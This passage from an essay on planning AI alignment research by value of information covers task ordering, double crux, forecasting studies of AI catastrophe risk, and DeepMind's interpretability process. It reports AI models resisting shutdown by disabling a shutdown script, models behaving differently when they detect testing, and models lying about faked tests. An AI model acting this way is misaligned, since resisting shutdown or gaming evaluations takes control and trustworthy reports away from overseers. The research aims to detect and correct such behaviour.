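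Another way to de-risk a project, suggested by Steinhardt, is to replace a component that is hard to build with a fake version that uses information the real one won't have, such as the correct answers to the test. If the whole system still performs badly, there is no reason to build the real component. This works less well when the main doubt is about the component itself.

### When the ordering rule breaks down

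That rule applies when every task must succeed. If the researcher has two ways to score deception and needs only one to work, it is better to start with the one that has the higher chance of success per week. Ünlüyurt (2025) reviews both rules in *Sequential testing problem* and notes that they hold when the outcomes are independent. If the outcomes are related, finding the best order is NP-complete, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every large case. A project with four tasks has only 24 possible orders, so a researcher can compare them all. It is harder to estimate how the outcomes depend on one another, for example how much less likely the score is to work if the legal team refuses to release real contracts.

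Research tasks also seldom fail on a fixed date. *Moonshots, Monkeys, and Pedestals* (Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc, 2026) examines management advice from Astro Teller, who runs Google's "moonshot" laboratory X. If a project is to have a monkey recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal, Teller advises training the monkey first, because the pedestal is no use without a trained monkey. When each task gets a single attempt, the working paper arrives at the same rule as above, with cost in place of time.

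In the paper's main model, each task is either impossible or possible, and a possible task takes a known average time. The longer someone works without success, the more likely it is that the task is impossible. Smirnov and colleagues prove that if the reward for the whole project is large enough compared with the costs, the task to start with is the one that would take the least time on average if it is possible. The chance that it is possible matters only when the average times are equal. People should therefore sometimes start with the task they are more confident they can do, as long as they have at least a little doubt about it.

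Failure becomes clear sooner on a task that should be quick. Suppose a task has a 90 percent chance of being possible and would take a week on average if it is. After four weeks without success, the chance that it is possible falls to 14 percent. For a task with a 40 percent chance of being possible that would take a year on average, four weeks without success lower that chance only to 38 percent.

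In their main model, where tasks might be impossible, Smirnov and colleagues find that people should stay with the task they started until it succeeds or they abandon the project. If every task is certain to be possible and only the time it will take is unknown, it can make sense to work on one for a while and then switch to another.

A failed attempt can also be ambiguous. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can keep thinking of new approaches to a problem without knowing how hard it is. When an approach fails, the approach may be wrong or the problem may be harder than expected. The best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, whereas someone who knew the difficulty would never go back. A researcher's failed first attempt at a deception score is weaker evidence that no score will work than the single figure of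 60 percent suggests. Steinhardt notes that experiments often test only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea, and recommends asking why an attempt failed before ruling the idea out.

### When the inputs are guesses

The 40 percent, the 60 units and the accuracy of the planned study are all guesses, and a formula can make them look more reliable than they are. A researcher can work out how wrong each guess would have to be to reverse the verdict. The next table does this for the study that costs 4 units and has an even chance of influencing the head of releases. That study falls 1 unit short of being worthwhile.

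| Input | Guess | The study becomes worth doing if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the head acts on the result | 50% | above 67% |
| Cost of the study | 4 | below 3 |
| How often the study is right | 80% | above 87% |
| Chance that the effect generalizes | 40% | between 47% and 53% |
| Benefit if the effect generalizes | 60 | between about 66 and 110 |
| Cost of the stage | 30 | between about 23 and 25 |
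| Number of releases the result applies to | 1 | 2 or more |

Any one of several small errors would reverse this verdict. The verdict on GiveDirectly is much more robust, because even if that information were worth a thousand times more, it would still be worth far too little to pay for.

Some inputs can be too high, as well as too low, for a study to be worth its cost. If the stage would bring 150 units, for example, the head should add it without waiting for a study. Researchers who argue that their question matters because the stakes are enormous can overlook that high stakes raise the value of an answer only while the choice is in doubt.

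Changing one input at a time can also miss combinations of changes that would alter the decision. If the chance of acting were 60 percent and the study cost 3.5 units, the study would be only just worth doing, though neither change would be enough alone. Jackson and colleagues warn that holding the other inputs at their best estimates ignores the uncertainty about them, and describe how to average over that uncertainty by computer simulation.

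They also recommend calculating the value of learning each input separately, known as the expected value of partial perfect information. Suppose the stage is equally likely to cost 20 or 40 units. If the head learned only the cost, they would add the stage at 20, for an average gain of 0.4 × 60 − 20 = 4, and ship now at 40. Learning the cost is therefore worth 2 units, compared with 12 for learning whether the effect generalizes. Learning both is also worth 12, because once the head knows the effect generalizes, the stage is worth adding at either cost. A team with time for one question would gain more by finding out whether the effect generalizes than by estimating the cost. Some forecasters similarly use the value of information to score questions they might ask.

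Guesses about a study's accuracy deserve particular suspicion. *Why do we continue gathering so much superfluous information*, an article from the German business school WHU, describes an experiment in which people could make a judgment with the information they had or pay for more. They bought too much, mainly because they overestimated its quality. Researchers could easily make the same mistake when estimating the accuracy of their own planned study. If the study is right 70 percent of the time instead of 80, its value falls from 6 units to 3, even if the head is certain to act on it.

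The easiest estimate to improve is usually the chance that someone will act on the answer. Suppose the head of releases knows whether the launch date can move, and the researcher does not. Without asking, the researcher should drop the study, which gains nothing. If the researcher asks first, there is an even chance that the date can move, which would make the study worth 6 − 4 = 2 units. Otherwise, the researcher drops it. The conversation takes a few minutes and is worth 1 unit on average, or $10,000 in this example.

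## Finding the belief on which the choice turns

The head of releases could say what the decision about the training stage depended on. Many people can't name the belief behind a choice so easily. Two people who disagree may spend weeks arguing about points that would not change either one's mind.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux for such disagreements. A double crux is a crux that both people share, so settling it would change one person's mind.

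### The double crux procedure

Duncan Sabien, who wrote CFAR's public explanation of the method, starts with two people who disagree about whether a statement, A, is true. They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about. The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false, and the person who believes A is false would accept it on learning that B is true. In Sabien's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes.

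CFAR's handbook divides the search into five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence is enough, for example if one person thinks a claim is 60 percent likely and the other 90 percent.
2. Make it specific. Define the terms, pick a particular case, and where possible discuss what to do instead of what is true.
3. Look for cruxes. Each person can list their own and then compare lists, or the two can work together, each saying what would make them drop their view.
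4. Test the candidate. Both people imagine B settled one way and then the other, and notice whether they would really change their minds.
5. Repeat. If B is still too vague to check, treat it as the new disagreement and look for a crux beneath it.

Suppose the researcher wants to add the training stage and the head of releases wants to ship without it. In the second step, they narrow the disagreement from whether honesty matters more than speed to whether to add the stage for one launch in June. In the third, both list the belief that the stage's effect holds on customers' tasks. In the fourth, the head imagines a clear success on contracts and still hesitates, because the stage might make the model slower. The study therefore has to measure the model's speed as well, or the model could ship without the stage even after a positive result.

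The third step, finding cruxes, is the hardest. Sabien admits that CFAR's teaching is "currently weakest" here, and that some people soon feel they have no deeper reasons for their position. One suggestion is for them to describe the better world they expect if they get their way, because predictions can bring out reasons that asking "why?" does not. Narrower questions help too, since it is easier to say how much of the next $10,000 should go to research than whether research matters more than advertising. Sabien also advises people to write down their own cruxes before hearing anyone else's.

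Some people have no single crux. Sabien mentions someone with eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. If only five hold, a finding against any one of them would change the conclusion, but if all eight hold, it would take findings against four. Before designing a study around one reason, a researcher should therefore ask how many of them the person already doubts.

B may be easier to check than A, even though it can look like a restatement of A because the three conditions, taken literally, mean that each person accepts both claims or rejects both. An experiment can measure whether the stage works on contracts, but not whether the company "should" add it.

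The method also requires both people to accept that they might be wrong, assume good faith, believe the question has an answer, and be curious about it. Sabien warns that a request to discuss underlying reasons can sound "like a trap" to someone already angry, and recommends going first in that case by showing what would change one's own mind. The support for the method comes from CFAR's experience in workshops. Sabien reports that even clumsy attempts seem to help and asks readers for anecdotes, but does not compare double crux with an ordinary careful conversation.

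### Cruxes for beliefs and cruxes for decisions

Two people can disagree widely about a risk and still choose the same action. In the earlier calculation, the training stage was worth adding if its effect had more than a 50 percent chance of generalizing. A manager who puts the chance at 10 percent and another who puts it at 40 percent would both ship now. They could spend a month finding out why their estimates differ, and they would still ship. Two managers at 48 and 52 percent would choose differently, even though their estimates are much closer.

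A crux for a belief is something that would change how likely a person thinks a claim is. It is also a crux for a decision only if it would change that likelihood enough to make another option better. CFAR's advice to discuss actions steers people toward cruxes for decisions, though the procedure works equally well on disagreements that don't affect any choice.

When one person makes the decision, a researcher needs to find only that person's crux. Suppose the head of releases would add the stage only if its effect generalizes beyond code, while the researcher would add it either way because many customers write code. Whether the effect generalizes is then a crux for the head but not for the researcher, so it isn't a double crux. The study is still worth considering because the head makes the decision. A shared crux matters more when two people must agree, such as a product director and a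 safety director who both have to sign off on a release.

### Skeptics and worriers about AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for cruxes in a much larger disagreement. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, but they often agreed about the near future. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, while AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

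*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that took the form of an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would move each side. The institute recruited two groups of 11. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well.

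The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, in which fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated on an online forum, and had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other group. On these calls they summarized each other's views and then proposed cruxes, mostly events that people could check by 2030. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and organizers together produced about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these questions and about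 an hour each on four.

The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The debate may have caused little of even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The study also had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the discussions.

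Each group could summarize the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they stayed so far apart. Both also expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The skeptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned put it at 40 percent.

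These dates reflected different starting assumptions. Skeptics tended to expect the world to change slowly and to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. An event before 2030 is unlikely to settle this kind of disagreement.

Scholars in other fields report more change in beliefs from adversarial collaborations. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants said that they or their opponent had changed beliefs, 24 percent said that neither had, and about 41 percent gave more complicated answers. Participants rarely abandoned their original theory. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, whereas the forecasters were arguing about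 an outcome that none of them could observe for decades.

### How much one answer would move a belief

Under CFAR's definition, something can be a crux even if it will almost certainly never happen. The skeptics, for instance, would have raised their median forecast to 1.3 percent if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they gave this a chance of about 0.25 percent, so they did not expect to learn much by waiting to find out whether it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and rank questions by the average change in belief, weighted by how likely each answer is.

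They named this average change "value of information", but it measures how far a belief would move, while the value of information for the head of releases measured how much better a choice would turn out. "Informativeness" is a clearer name for it. If p is today's probability of catastrophe, c is the chance that the crux event happens, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of catastrophe if it does and doesn't happen, then

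informativeness = c · D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) · D(p₀, p)

Here D(q, p) = q · log(q / p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / (1 − p)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability q is from the old probability p. It gives small changes more weight when the old probability is low, which is useful when half the participants begin near 0.1 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Alice also thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, Alice's forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28 percent. The forecast for the other case follows from these figures, because the two have to average out to 20 percent:

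(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157, or 15.7 percent.

With base-10 logarithms, the distance from 20 to 28 percent is about 0.0080 and the distance from 20 to 15.7 percent is about 0.0027. The informativeness is therefore 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. The most Alice could learn from any question is 0.217, the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's crux provides 2.08 percent of that, which would have placed it among the concerned group's best questions.

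At the other extreme, the project's public data, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, includes a skeptic under the alias Eve who put the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent. Eve saw a 15 percent chance that AI would play a large part in major cyberattacks, including one that killed or injured at least a hundred people. Eve's forecast would have stayed at 3 percent whether or not this happened, so the question had an informativeness of zero for Eve, however important cyberattacks are.

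A low starting forecast also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1 percent can't, without inconsistency, give more than a 10 percent chance to an answer that would raise it to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent.

### How much one answer would narrow a disagreement

The second score, value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people's views would be, on average, once they knew the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

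The best shared crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar organization would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the real world. METR, formerly ARC Evals, tests models for dangerous abilities. One of two versions of this question was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next-best question was the most convergent for seven.

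For this crux the pair in the middle of the ranking was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

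A discovery would push the two further apart, and finding nothing would bring them closer. To weight these cases, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts for the discovery by taking the geometric mean of their odds:

√((0.15 / 0.85) × (0.315 / 0.685)) = 0.285

Odds of 0.285 correspond to a probability of 0.285 / 1.285, or about 22.2 percent. The arithmetic average of the gaps, weighted by probability, is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The published figure is slightly lower because Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which it falls by 5.35 percent. Taking 5.35 percent off the original gap of 22.7 points leaves 21.48 points.

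So the best crux from eight weeks of work would be expected to narrow a gap of almost 23 points by about one. Nearly all of that change comes from Yael becoming less worried if the tests find nothing, while Blake's forecast barely changes.

A shared crux is possible because people can disagree about how likely each answer is. Each person's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each answer, weighted by how likely they think that answer is. If Blake and Yael gave the discovery the same chance, the expected gap between their forecasts in percentage points would not narrow, provided that Yael remained the more worried of the two whatever the answer. In the calculation, the gap narrows because Yael gives the discovery a higher chance than their combined forecast does. A good question for reducing a disagreement is therefore one on which people make different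 predictions but would respond similarly to the answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe an ideal case in which Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40 percent. Both would put it at 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1 percent if it did not. They differ because Alice gives such growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. Finding out in 2030 whether it had happened would remove almost all of their disagreement. The 22 participants in the study found no question that would do the same for them.

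### Each group's best questions

The next table gives the median informativeness of several questions for each group, as a share of what a participant would learn from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen.

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
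| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 0% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% |

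Except on the METR question, answers that would inform one group would mostly not change the other's views. The concerned group's best questions were largely about alignment and the people who work on it. The skeptics wanted to know whether AI would seek power or cause harm, and whether anything could kill everyone. News about alignment researchers would probably even widen the disagreement, because concerned participants would respond to it and most skeptics would not.

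Each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question shows whom the participants trust, but a researcher can't answer it with an experiment. It would be more useful to apply CFAR's fifth step and ask those people which result would change their view.

Most participants had a question that was more informative for them than their group's best one. Among the concerned, half had a top question that provided at least 5 percent of the possible information, and among the skeptics, half had one that provided at least 9.5 percent. A researcher with one decision-maker to inform should therefore ask what that person finds important instead of relying on a list of what people in the field do.

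Participants could also draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Some of the concerned group thought the METR finding would mean dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would be mildly reassuring because it would show that the tests worked in time. A researcher who assumes that an alarming result will alarm everyone may be wrong about what the audience will do next.

### Would the answers change what anyone does?

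Suppose a government is considering a costly safety law that is worth passing only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5 percent. Yael supports the law and Blake opposes it. If METR finds the abilities, Yael's forecast rises to 30.5 percent and Blake's to 0.22 percent, so neither changes sides. Neither changes sides if METR finds nothing. The answer could change Yael's position only on a law with a threshold between 19.4 and 30.5 percent, and Blake's only on one with a threshold between 0.196 and 0.22 percent.

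So their best shared crux may have no value for the choice they disagree about, though it could be very valuable for a narrower one, such as whether to release the model that METR tested. A developer making that choice could act on the finding at once, without any view about the year 2100.

Some of the disagreement may not affect policy. When the ultimate question was changed to whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median forecasts were 1 percent for the skeptics and 32 percent for the concerned group. One skeptic quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance called for the same policy response, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold". Another said that a 1 percent risk was high. If these two and a concerned participant were advising a government, they would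 do better to discuss whether a proposed law would work and what it would cost than why their forecasts differ.

The project left decisions out, which was reasonable because the participants' task was to explain a disagreement. A team that wants to inform a decision could use the same method with a different ultimate question. Participants could forecast whether a particular law would do more good than harm, rather than whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and look for events that would change their answer.

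### Getting better questions from interviews

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested another way to find informative questions. From May 2022 to October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100, then named events that would shift this estimate a lot and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening. An event could depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a branching tree.

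McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each outcome would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, with a p-value of .025. For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

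The best interview question was about AI causing deaths on a large scale and society failing to respond effectively. On average, it provided 6.34 percent of the possible information, compared with 0.28 percent for the best platform question, which was about success in aligning superhuman AI. The interviews also produced more questions about alignment and concrete harms and fewer about the speed of AI progress.

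With only eight raters, one unusual forecaster can shift an average a lot. The raters also had to make quick guesses about unlikely events many decades away. And the platforms had never tried to find questions that bear on extinction, since their users often pick topics for other reasons. The comparison is good evidence that asking for informative questions produces more of them. It does not show how much the tree-shaped interviews contributed, because no group of experts wrote down their best questions without such an interview.

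As in the adversarial collaboration, the scores measure changes in a belief. A question could be nine times as informative about extinction and still have no effect on a funder who would make the same grants at any risk above 0.1 percent.

The method is also expensive, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest shorter interviews that each yield one or two questions, which a small project could manage. If the aim is to inform a decision, the interviewer could ask "What would make you choose the other option, and how likely is it?" instead of "What would change your estimate?"

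### Forecasts and a $25 million call for benchmarks

This line of work seems to have helped change a decision in one public case. The tournament had shown that skeptical and concerned participants disagreed about the danger even though they expected similar progress on existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, so their disagreement could not be about how fast those scores would rise. In November 2023, according to its later call for proposals, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited researchers to build harder tests for AI agents.

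The funder's text supports a connection. Under the heading "existing benchmarks cannot settle crucial debates", Open Philanthropy argued that people with different starting views could draw very different conclusions from the available evidence, and cited the tournament in a footnote. In another footnote, it cited the adversarial collaboration, then unpublished, as preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests could change people's minds.

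The call also described the tests the funder wanted in terms close to a double crux. High scores should make a skeptical expert much more open to the idea that AI agents could soon automate important professions or pose catastrophic risks, and low scores should make a worried expert less concerned for now. To make this likely, the funder preferred tasks from real professions to games, and wanted the hardest tasks to take a human expert at least a few hours. It eventually awarded $25 million in grants.

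The institute's chief executive has since written that the tournament partly inspired the call and that the funder had told the institute so. The funder used the findings in the argument of its text. But it also relied on published criticisms of benchmarks and its own conversations with AI researchers, so it might have made a similar call without the tournament. The funder's default option is not on record.

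The adversarial collaboration also had an advantage that few alignment projects have, which was a decision-maker close at hand. Open Philanthropy had paid for the work, and its staff had recommended some of the participants. The funder could use the results before publication, and they did not have to pass through several other organizations to reach someone who could act on them.

The call is evidence that the funding decision changed, or at least became better supported. It doesn't show whether the new benchmarks then changed what developers or governments did. In February 2025 the funder opened another call that again asked for benchmarks relevant to catastrophic risks, along with better evaluation methods and better access for outside testers.

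### The 2026 dispute over forecasting

In 2026 a critic who had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction platform, argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it without demonstrably improving decisions. The critic compared this with the results of other causes they funded, which included hens out of cages, lives saved from malaria, and AI laws that had passed or nearly passed. The critic thought that forecasters had started with a tool and then looked for problems it might solve, and that the work felt productive mainly because it was fun.

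The $100 million covers far more than the search for cruxes, including prediction platforms, tournaments, training and software. The criticism could therefore be right about most of the spending but wrong about a study designed around a particular choice. This is hard to tell because nobody has published a breakdown of which projects began with a decision.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of its influence was confidential, and that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as their models become more capable and had advised senior US national security officials and government agencies. The public evidence included the call for benchmarks and citations in major reports. The chief executive suggested comparing the institute with think tanks and organizations that publish data, whose effects are also diffuse, but conceded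 that fitting forecasts to decision-makers' needs was still difficult.

Confidentiality is a plausible explanation, since a company has good reasons not to publish how it made a security decision, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the claim. One reader objected that a forecast which "informed" a policy may have made it worse. Another thought the companies would probably have adopted the same policies anyway. Both objections concern the default option. To answer them, the institute would need to show what a company had planned before it saw the forecasts, and why the change was an improvement. The chief executive said the institute had shared case studies with its funders, who could assess them privately, and hoped to publish more.

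Citations are weaker evidence than such case studies. A government report can cite a forecast to support a recommendation its authors had already chosen.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the argument, had already reorganized its support by the time of the dispute. It closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, but continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for managing the arrival of transformative AI. Forecasting projects seeking money from that fund may now have to compete directly with other ways of reducing the same risks. The closure could make applicants explain more often who will use a forecast and for what, though it is not an admission that the critic was right.

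## Designing the study so that different results lead to different choices

A study can fail to change a decision even when the researcher knows who will decide, by when, and which belief the choice depends on. This can happen because no likely result would have justified the other option, or because nobody agreed beforehand how large an effect had to be. Before the first experiment, the researcher can prevent this by listing the possible results and what the decision-maker would do after each, dropping measurements that wouldn't change any action, choosing a baseline, and setting a threshold and a stopping date.

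*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) recommends a similar order to organizations considering an AI tool. In its example, a railway operator might use AI to rank job applicants. Before anyone picks a metric, the staff write down the coming decisions, such as whether to go ahead with a pilot, and what they would need to know. They turn a manager's worry that the tool creates rework into a question about productivity, and then into something to measure. They also separate what they can learn from the tool's outputs from what they can learn only by watching people use it. The example shows how to carry out the steps but doesn't test whether they improve decisions.

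### From results to actions

In the training-stage example, the head of releases has until the end of June, and will add the stage only if its effect holds on customers' tasks, such as summarizing contracts, without slowing the model down much. In May, the researcher lists the possible results and asks the head to fill in the second column:

| Result on customers' tasks | What the head would do |
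|---|---|
| Deception falls a lot, and the model is as fast as before | Add the stage |
| Deception falls a lot, but the model is much slower | Ship now |
| Deception falls a little | Ship now |
| Deception stays the same or rises | Ship now, and drop the stage from plans for the next model |
| No clear result in time | Ship now |

If every row had the same action, the researcher could stop here and save six weeks. The last row, which is easy to forget, shows that a study too small to give a clear answer has the same effect on this launch as one that finds the stage useless.

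The researcher's draft plan also includes measuring deception on coding tasks, where in the model a lie shows up, and how users rate the model's tone. The researcher cuts all three because no result from them would move the head to a row with a different action. Speed stays in the plan, but it matters only if deception falls a lot, so the researcher can measure it last and skip it if the stage fails on contracts.

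The study should also measure how often the model writes that it suspects a test. This appears in no row, but it can change the head's decision by changing what another result means. If the model is honest about contracts only when it thinks someone is checking, the head could learn little from a large fall in deception about what customers will see.

### Baseline, threshold and stopping date

Researchers have to choose the baseline before the threshold, because the baseline determines how good the new method must be. Suppose the stage removes 80 percent of deceptive answers on coding tasks. If it did the same on customers' tasks, it would prevent deception costing 60 units, with a unit worth $10,000 as before. If the benefit is proportional to the deception removed, every 10 percentage points are worth 7.5 units. The stage costs 30 units, so compared with the unchanged model, it breaks even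 when it removes 40 percent of deceptive answers on customers' tasks.

A colleague then suggests adding a sentence to the model's standing instructions that tells it to report any step it skipped. This costs almost nothing. Suppose it removes 20 percent of deceptive answers, and that the stage makes the sentence redundant. If the stage turns out to remove 50 percent, the options compare as follows:

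| Option | Deception removed | Benefit | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship now | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship with the extra sentence | 20% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Add the stage | 50% | 37.5 | 30 | 7.5 |

The stage looks worth adding when compared with the unchanged model, but not when compared with the extra sentence. To be the better choice, the stage must prevent more than 45 units of harm, which means removing more than 60 percent of deceptive answers. The researcher and the head write down 60 percent as the threshold.

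The study also has to be large enough to show which side of the threshold the true effect is on. Suppose the unchanged model deceives in 10 percent of contract summaries, and the stage actually removes only 40 percent of this deception. If the researcher scores 200 summaries from each version, the measured reduction will reach 60 percent by chance about one time in seven. With 2,000 from each version, this would almost never happen.

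The deadline sets the stopping date. If the engineers need ten days to prepare the stage, the head needs the result by June 20, however many summaries the researcher has scored. The researcher should also fix the number of summaries in advance, since stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a lucky pass more likely. If there is no effect, someone who tests for one five times as the data come in, each time at the 5 percent significance level, still has about a 14 percent chance of finding one.

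### Google DeepMind's North Star and proxy task

Much alignment research concerns future models, so nobody has a June deadline and nobody can test the real thing. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published a process for such cases. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, partly because it was disappointed with the progress, and toward problems on which it could measure success. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out three levels, with the team's main example in the last column:

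| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | How the work could help the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) go well | Developers need to evaluate how well aligned future models are |
| North Star | A meaningful intermediate goal on that path | Stop models acting differently when someone tests them |
| Proxy task | An objective task that researchers can try today | Find a current model that behaves differently because it recognizes a test, and suppress the difference |

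The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they had made progress toward the North Star. If not, they look for another task.

Bayes' rule shows what separates a good task from a bad one. Suppose a team gives its new lie detector a 20 percent chance of catching strategic deception in future models. As a proxy task, it tries the detector on cases in which a model openly writes "I should lie now". A detector that would work on strategic deception passes 90 percent of the time, but one that wouldn't still passes 80 percent of the time. Passing barely raises the team's confidence:

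0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.22

A harder task might use real cases of models lying about tests they had faked. If a detector that would work passes this task 70 percent of the time, and one that would not work passes 10 percent of the time, then a pass raises the team's confidence that its detector would work from 20 to 64 percent.

Like the informativeness scores in the forecasting studies, this check covers a belief but not what anyone would do afterwards. A team can also write down an action that depends on the belief. For example, the team leader might assign two engineers to use the detector on the next model if it has at least an even chance of working. Only the hard task could then change the assignment.

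One of the team's own studies bore on such a choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was working through math problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing them, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team wanted to know whether behavior that looks misaligned really is misaligned. Google DeepMind explains in a companion post that the answer matters because a model caught scheming calls for an alarm and a thorough fix, while a confused one needs only milder measures.

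The team first read the reasoning that the model wrote out, because this took the least effort. The reasoning suggested a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. The team predicted that the model would stop resisting if the instructions said that shutdown came first, and when they added this instruction, the model always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resist even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

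The study also illustrates the team's advice to try simple baselines, such as rewording a prompt, before building anything complicated. This applies even when a researcher chose a problem because it seemed to require looking inside the model.

### Two weeks of exploration

Google DeepMind uses another version of the process for projects that begin with curiosity. Researchers start in a setting likely to be useful for several reasons, such as bad behavior in a model that people use. They avoid very small models, whose quirks may not carry over to larger ones. They can then explore whatever looks interesting for a fixed period, which the team tries to keep to two weeks. Every few days, they stop to ask what the main idea is.

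At the end of the period, the researchers look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a certain change to the model. The team wants the prediction to concern behavior and not only the model's internal parts, because "this component represents suspicion of tests" is weaker evidence than "strengthening it makes the model blackmail people more often." If the researchers can't find a task, they should drop the project or give themselves one extension with its own end date. The team suggests discussing this decision with somebody outside the project.

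One exploratory project compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers made the base model continue from "Wait", it corrected itself fairly well. They guessed that the base model already had this skill but didn't use it at the right times. They devised a task only after making this guess. In the task, the reasoning model did little except determine when the base model went back, and this recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

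The two-week limit is a judgment from experience, and the team says the right length depends on how slow and expensive the experiments are. At the two-week check, the researcher should stop by default and continue only if they have a result. Without a set date, most researchers would probably carry on.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

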